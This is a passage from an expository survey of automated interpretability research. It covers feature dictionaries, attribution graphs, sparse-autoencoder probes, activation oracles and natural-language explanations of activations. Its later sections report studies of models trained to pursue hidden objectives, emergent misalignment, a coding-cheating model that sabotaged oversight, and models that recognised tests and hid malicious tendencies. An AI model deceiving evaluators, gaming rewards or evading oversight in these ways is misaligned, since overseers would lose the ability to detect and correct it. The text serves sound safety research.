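A larger dictionary can include rare concepts that a smaller one had no room for. It can also divide a feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose a model represents Monday as the pair of activations (1, 0.5) and Tuesday as (1, −0.5). If the dictionary has room for only one entry, the best choice is a general "weekday" direction, (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25 on either day. With room for two, it can have an entry for each day and rebuild both perfectly. The larger dictionary has a lower error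 but no entry for weekdays in general.

Neither dictionary is wrong, and a label could be accurate in both. But someone who finishes labelling one dictionary can't assume that its list of concepts is complete or that a larger dictionary would contain the same ones. Retraining also changes the list, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found with transcoders.

### Rewriting a layer in words

If a layer's explanations were complete, they should be able to replace the layer's own calculations when the model runs. Paulo and Belrose tried this with the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. It is a harder test than OpenAI's ablation scoring, which replaced one neuron at a time, because errors in thousands of explanations can add up.

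They first trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, of which at most 32 could be active on any token. EleutherAI's pipeline then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature. To run the rewritten layer, they

1. gave Llama 3 8B a passage and one feature's explanation, and had it predict how strongly the last token activates the feature, on a scale from 0 to 9;
2. repeated this for all 32,768 features;
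3. adjusted the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it really is;
4. kept the 32 highest predictions and set the rest to zero;
5. fed the result through the transcoder's remaining weights and let Pythia finish its prediction.

The third step was needed because Llama predicted strong activations far too often. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000, the adjustment keeps roughly the highest 0.1% of Llama's predictions above zero and matches them, in order, to the sizes of the feature's real activations.

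They ran this on 10,000 passages, which took 327 million predictions. The table compares the results with earlier versions of Pythia, saved during training.

| Sixth feed-forward layer | Training data at which the original model did equally well |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| Replaced by the transcoder | About 25% |
| Transcoder with all activations predicted from explanations | 10–15% |
| Output set to zero | About the same as the row above |

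The explanations therefore added almost nothing here, since a predictor that ignored them and always answered "inactive" would have done only slightly worse. Results for the sparse autoencoder were similar. When the researchers replaced only some of the features, choosing those with the highest detection scores did less damage than choosing at random, but random choices did more damage than setting the layer's output to zero. Without the adjustment in step 3, replacing even 20% of the features ruined the model's performance.

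The main cause was false alarms. Even if the predictor were right about 99% of inactive features, it would wrongly mark more than 300 as active on each token, ten times the number that really are. Paulo and Belrose found that it was right about only about 80% of them, which would mean around 6,500 false alarms for 32 real activations. The adjustment removes most of these false alarms, but it also removes many correct predictions.

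Ordinary scores make it hard to see how often an explanation wrongly predicts that a feature is active. A judge in a detection test usually sees equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so an explanation can score fairly well even if the judge is wrong about a fifth of the inactive ones. In a running model, inactive features outnumber active ones by about a thousand to one, so the same error rate would produce far more false positives than correct detections. The researchers suggest writing explanations from pairs of very similar features, so that each explanation also describes when its feature is inactive.

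When the adjustment was based on the real activations in the test passages, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer's output set to zero. This gave the system information it wouldn't normally have, but the result suggests that the explanations contain something useful. Llama 3 8B is a weak simulator by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might raise fewer false alarms from the same explanations.

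Even a perfect result would have replaced only part of the layer with explanations. The explanations replaced the calculation of when each feature fires, but the feature's effect on later layers still came from the transcoder's numerical weights.

### From labels to circuits

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI also said it hoped to explain whole circuits automatically. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, are a major attempt to trace circuits in a commercial model, but people did much of the interpreting.

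An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at one particular next token. Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. They add the reconstruction errors back in as "error nodes", so that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The effect of one feature on another then becomes a simple product:

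effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The total input to a feature is the sum of these effects. For instance, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.8, the total from the two is 1.8.

Lindsey and colleagues used such a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

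However, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable, and none of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough.

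Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even those successes reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their graphs don't show what is in the error nodes or why attention moved information from one token to another. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words, and hoped that AI might help with longer prompts.

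### Automating the graphs

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released software for making attribution graphs of open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Several groups have since worked on automating the labelling and grouping.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses fixed rules to explain features automatically. It names each feature after the token that activates it most, or the token it seems to promote, and groups features with the same name and role. A feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" is named "Texas", and one that promotes "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". To test a group, the researchers suppress it, amplify the group for a different concept, and compare the effect with that of changing equally influential features chosen without regard to meaning. The rules are easy to check, but a name taken from a single token won't describe an abstract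 feature well.

*ADAG* (2026) extends OpenAI's 2023 method from single neurons to supernodes. It shows Transluce's trained explainer which words in a passage caused a supernode to activate, rather than just where it was active. It also measures how much the supernode contributes to each likely next token, so its descriptions can cover what the supernode does as well as what activates it.

The strongest results so far come from a simpler approach. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and ask it to group the features into supernodes. By automated measures, these supernodes were as interpretable as those made by people. For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the model produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas.

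The team then annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and had another model flag the interesting ones for people to review. Annotating them by hand would take one person about a year and a half, at three hours per graph. Automating this step removes much of the labour that limited Anthropic's work in 2025, but it leaves the error nodes and the fixed attention patterns unexplained. The 97% also comes from a task where the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for. Nobody knew this for the Wikipedia graphs, so a person still has to work out whether a flagged graph shows something real.

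## Have automatic explanations helped to find safety problems?

Automatic explanations have helped researchers investigate safety problems, but mostly ones they already knew about or had planted in a model themselves. In the best-documented case, researchers identified the important features from changes in activations and experiments on the model, and only then used the written labels. A much simpler tool is usually better at recognising a known problem in new text.

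### The objection of August 2023

Three months after OpenAI's paper, the essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* argued that interpretability was a poor way to catch deceptive models. It put the neuron paper under the heading "enumerative safety", a term borrowed from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Enumerative safety means listing everything a model represents and then checking the list for anything related to dangerous abilities or intentions.

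The essay's main argument against this was that no single feature is dangerous. If a unit responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. A model becomes dangerous through high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness (knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in). These abilities are made up of ordinary parts, such as knowing the date, and removing those parts would make the model less useful. A system could also deceive people even if none of its parts looked suspicious.

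There might not be a deceptive thought to find. The essay quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a model that has never had a chance to seize power needn't have planned for one, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for waking up in a jungle. Inspecting such a model's activations on ordinary text would reveal no deceptive thought, however good the labels were.

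The essay also made a more testable claim, that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. It said that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a GPT model, DeepMind would far more likely have found it with ordinary prompting than with interpretability alone. It cited as a precedent the automatic labelling of neurons in image models, which had not changed how people made those models more robust.

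Replies to the essay disputed its reasoning more than its facts. One commenter said that breakthroughs open up uses nobody can foresee, as electricity did. The essay had quoted a researcher on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability. That researcher replied that the alternatives were even harder. For example, reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) might not work, because the model needn't write down its deception legibly. The essay's author later wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect and that interpretability looked more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still held the same view of what the field should prioritise.

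### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test an auditing tool by giving a model a hidden objective and seeing whether auditors can find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 in what they called an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

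Three of the teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not find it.

This shows that access to a model's internals and training data is valuable, but not how much the labelled features contributed, because the successful teams had the training data too. A feature can lead an investigator to the training documents that activate it, but the investigator still has to read them. Semantic search, which looks for documents by meaning and doesn't need access to the model's internals, was also a good way to find the relevant material. The result partly supports the essay, because some of what the autoencoder did could be done without it.

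### Persona features

OpenAI's strongest result concerned a problem that other researchers had discovered by testing models' behaviour. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with security holes, may start to behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause. The team included Dan Mossing, who co-wrote the 2023 neuron paper.

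The team first reproduced the problem in many subjects, using 6,000 examples of bad advice for each. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The team measured misalignment with 44 prompts of this kind and an automated grader.

They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning:

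1. They ran both versions on the 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They kept 1,000 features from this ranking.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each feature, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. They kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
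3. They steered the fine-tuned models away from the same ten features, and misalignment fell.
4. They worked out what the ten features meant by reading the texts that activated them most, with help from explanations that OpenAI's o3 model wrote using the approach of the 2023 paper.

So the search did not use the automatic labels. By the time anyone needed a label, only ten of the 2.1 million features were left, few enough for people to read the examples themselves.

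The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training by having it play a character). Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. According to the team, GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

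#### Could someone have found them by reading labels?

The ten labels are a small test of enumerative safety, and they confirm the essay's point that a label can be a poor guide to danger. Someone looking for danger in a list of 2.1 million features would probably have noticed "toxic persona" but passed over "understatement", "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration". These three features also made GPT-4o misbehave when the team strengthened them.

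But a single feature indicated misalignment more reliably than the essay had suggested. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the team's main comparison, and one prompt was enough to measure it.

The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. When the team mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% incorrect data, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but in other tests it showed more deception and sabotaged oversight more.

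Developers can use a feature as a warning only if they already know which one to watch. The team made a partial attempt to remove this requirement by repeating the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, leaving out the prompts that were known to bring out the bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An automatic system could label 100 features very cheaply, and a person could read the labels in an afternoon. This is probably the most promising role for automatic labels in the study, but the team didn't test whether someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have noticed the problem this way.

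Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, and a grader could detect it reliably. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misbehaviour was likely to be one of the biggest changes inside the model.

The team also found clues in a model's written reasoning. They trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for wrong answers, and it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". A reader could have guessed at the same mechanism from that text, without an autoencoder. The features were more useful in GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, and they allowed the team to test the explanation by steering.

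Later work suggests that the result extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues compared features in four open models before and after fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and returned the rate of misbehavior in misaligned models to nearly its original level. The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

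### Recognising harmful requests

Finding a cause is one kind of safety work. Another is monitoring, where a developer already knows what to look for and wants to recognise it in millions of new conversations. The standard tool is a linear probe, which takes the model's activations x and computes

score = w · x + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training on examples that people have marked as positive or negative. The probe learns one direction in the model's activations and doesn't need a dictionary, a label or an explainer model.

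In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could beat linear probes at detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar kinds of request. A probe that uses only a few meaningful autoencoder features should be less likely than a linear probe to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples.

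They made the task deliberately hard by disguising some harmful requests with jailbreaks and including some harmless requests that contained harmful text but only asked the model to count the words in that text. The training set had 4,046 examples. A further 3,850 came from other datasets and used different disguises, such as a different role-playing prompt or an instruction to repeat the text in capitals.

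The linear probe's AUC (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single features did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

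Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstructions lost some of the information about harmful intent. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the original ones, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Labels helped the team find a flaw in its data, but they had no role in the detection itself, because the team chose features by their activations. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this before training the final probes. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to autoencoders, since the linear probe benefited from the correction of a problem that an autoencoder had revealed.

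The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still expected autoencoders to help with exploring puzzling behaviour, but they no longer thought that a little more work would make models easy to understand, and they suspected that the field had put too much effort into the method. They based this on their own negative results and several from other groups. In one of these, a study by Apollo Research, linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, which is close to the use OpenAI had cared about most in 2023.

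### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

One of those other results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same idea on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. It isn't a fully independent check, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, but it covers far more tasks.

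For each task, the researchers found the features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They then tested whether adding these autoencoder probes to a set of five ordinary methods improved results. With and without the autoencoder probes, they chose the method that did best on a validation set and scored it on new data.

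With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe did best on the validation set for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered the average score. The researchers also tried small training sets, unbalanced ones, mislabelled examples and text from a different source. These conditions should have favoured meaningful features, but on average the autoencoder probes gave no advantage in any of them.

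Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one biology task, using the strongest activation of each feature anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of the tasks they sampled, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from the whole prompt. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising results at first "tricked" the researchers, then disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

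#### What the labels added

The study also had language models label the features that best predicted each task. The table shows three of them. The second column gives the AUC when a probe uses that feature alone.

| Task | AUC | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Is the headline from Obama's presidency? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation |
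| Does the sentence mention a living room? | 0.99 in English, 0.64 in French | Mentions of living rooms |

The Italy feature responds to Italian subjects, so its label is wrong. Anyone searching the labels for "Italy" would miss a feature that picks out the subject almost perfectly, and someone searching for "deception" could miss a relevant feature in the same way.

The Obama feature's label is probably right, but it suggests that the feature predicts the answer through an accident of the data. The living-room label is accurate for English text but too broad for other languages. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. A monitor built on that feature would fail if a user changed language.

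Language models could use the labels to remove misleading features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the eight features that best predicted a task, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by how relevant their descriptions sounded. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on text from a different source by 0.02 and 0.05. The automatic labels alone were enough to produce this improvement, but it was much smaller than the drop in AUC when the probes were applied to new text.

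As at DeepMind, features helped most with finding faults in the data. In one dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that fires mainly on full stops could distinguish the two with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts usually ended in a full stop and people's in a space. They then showed that one could also find this fault by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the passages with the highest scores. The features were more convenient, because websites such as Neuronpedia already had labels and examples for them.

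These two studies are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to monitor for something a developer can already define. They are weaker evidence against using autoencoders to discover unknown problems, because training a probe requires examples of the problem. Deception by a capable model falls between these cases, since developers know to look for it but may have no real examples to train on.

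### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Since late 2025, several groups have largely skipped the catalogue of features. They train a language model to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. A user can then ask about the problem without first finding the right feature.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models of this kind to answer any question about a set of activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the examined model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

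h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling matters because activations from different layers can differ greatly in size. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it, so that v doesn't dominate the sum.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, making yes-or-no judgements about texts, and predicting the words just before or after the place the activations came from. The last task needs no human labelling, so researchers can produce as many examples of it as they like. Training took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with eight billion parameters.

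#### Tests on models with secrets

The tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed coded instructions in the prompt without revealing them. The oracle received one direct question and the activations from a conversation that didn't mention the secret. A separate test used models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. In that test, the oracle received the difference between the original model's activations and the fine-tuned model's, and an automated investigator read its answers and guessed what had changed.

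| Test | Activation oracle | Best earlier interpretability method |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word | 21% | 4% |
| State the hidden instruction | 59% | 52% |
| Say what the fine-tuning changed | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

A score of 2 out of 5 in the last test means that the investigator identified the subject of the bad advice but did not conclude that the model was misaligned. Most of these models behaved well on other subjects, so there may have been nothing more to find.

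In two of three secret-keeping tests, the oracles also matched or beat the best methods that look only at a model's behaviour. The best such method for those tests was very simple. The researchers began a sentence like "The secret is..." as if the user had written it and let the model finish. The 2023 essay had called for this kind of comparison, and interpretability did reasonably well in it.

Even so, with a success rate of 21%, the oracle named the wrong word about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrongly and nearly always gives an answer, because it was not trained to express doubt. A real audit would have no answer key, and a wrong answer would read just like a right one. An oracle also gives no reasons, so an investigator has to check each answer in some other way.

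#### Reading the prompt back

Another concern is text inversion, where an oracle might reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then answer using only that text. Its answers would be correct, but a developer who already has the prompt would learn nothing from them.

To test whether an oracle could extract information that wasn't in the prompt, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave the oracle activations from prompts that contained only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". If the oracle could say that her favourite food was pizza, the information must have come from what the model had learned. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore extracted some of what the models had learned, but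 the open models got over 80% right when asked directly.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes text inversion as a serious obstacle to evaluating these systems. It identifies faults in the original training data and proposes training on better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text that the examined model wrote itself. The paper predicts that most of the remaining improvement will come from a better training task, which nobody has yet found.

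*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains an encoder to compress a model's activations into a few active concepts from a list, and a decoder to predict the text that follows using those concepts. Both can learn from ordinary web text. In principle, a person could check the decoder's answer against the concepts it used, which isn't possible with an activation oracle. But each concept needs its own label, and these labels may also be unreliable.

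### Explanations in plain text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders take the same idea further, since they describe an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to automated investigators to audit a model that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. These investigators did better than those with other tools, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. That is an advance on the 2025 auditing game, in which all the successful teams had the data.

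Here an investigator reads the automatic explanation directly and has no list of top examples to compare it with, so invented details are more dangerous than they were in a catalogue of neurons. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the original study found two rough guides to accuracy. General themes were more reliable, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. An investigator could therefore treat "this is about a test" as a lead if it appears at several tokens in a row, and largely ignore a name or a quotation that appears at only one.

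A more basic doubt is whether investigators can learn anything from these explanations that isn't in the prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment by Anurin on the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. He found that they mostly summarise their input and invent quotations from it. One model's explanations could even be used to reconstruct another model's activations, though the reconstruction was worse by an amount equal to 20% to 60% of the improvement from the final stage of training. If the explanations described the private workings of one model, they should be much less useful for another.

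An earlier experiment by Chalnev, described in the same paper, shows how a good reconstruction can mislead. His system's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. An explanation can therefore identify an activation without mentioning the property a safety team cares about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this its central criticism, especially for cases where someone will act on the text.

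*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proposes a different training reward as a remedy. The original method scores an explanation by the squared error of a single best guess at the activation. Suppose one explanation fits activations that are equally likely to be −1 or 1, and another fits activations spread in a bell curve around 0 with the same variance. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average squared error, so the two explanations earn the same reward. The new method distinguishes them by rewarding explanations for predicting the whole distribution of possible activations. In tests on three families of open models, it kept the explanations about as useful as before and slowed the growth of unsupported details, but didn't eliminate them.

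### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which represents an activation as a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The method avoids invented sentences because no explainer writes any.

It works by measuring how small changes spread through the model. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activation h at one layer would alter the activations at the final layer, for the current token and every later one. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 prompts. If nudging one number up by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.003 on average, the corresponding entry is 0.3. All the entries together form a matrix J for that layer, and the reading is

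lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm is a rescaling step, W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one context and leave the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When the model processed suspicious search results, the lens showed that it had detected an attempt to give it hidden instructions.

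In alignment tests, the lens showed words about leverage, manipulation and panic that didn't appear in the model's output. Sometimes it also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. It would have passed those tests if the researchers had looked only at its behaviour. This kind of problem motivated OpenAI in 2023.

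Anthropic had reported something similar in 2025 in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model. Researchers suppressed internal representations related to recognising a test, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. This interpretability work showed that good test results depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested.

The lens also worked on two models with planted problems. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. But the researchers knew what they had planted, which makes it much easier to see that a word like "bias" in a list is significant.

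In all of these cases a person had to interpret the words, with little help from the lens. A word such as "trick" could mean that the model intends to trick the user or that it suspects the user of tricking it, and only further experiments can distinguish between the two. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token (apart from some extensions), its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it can't read most of what the model represents. If a model's harmful behaviour came from processes that the model couldn't put into words, the lens would probably miss them.
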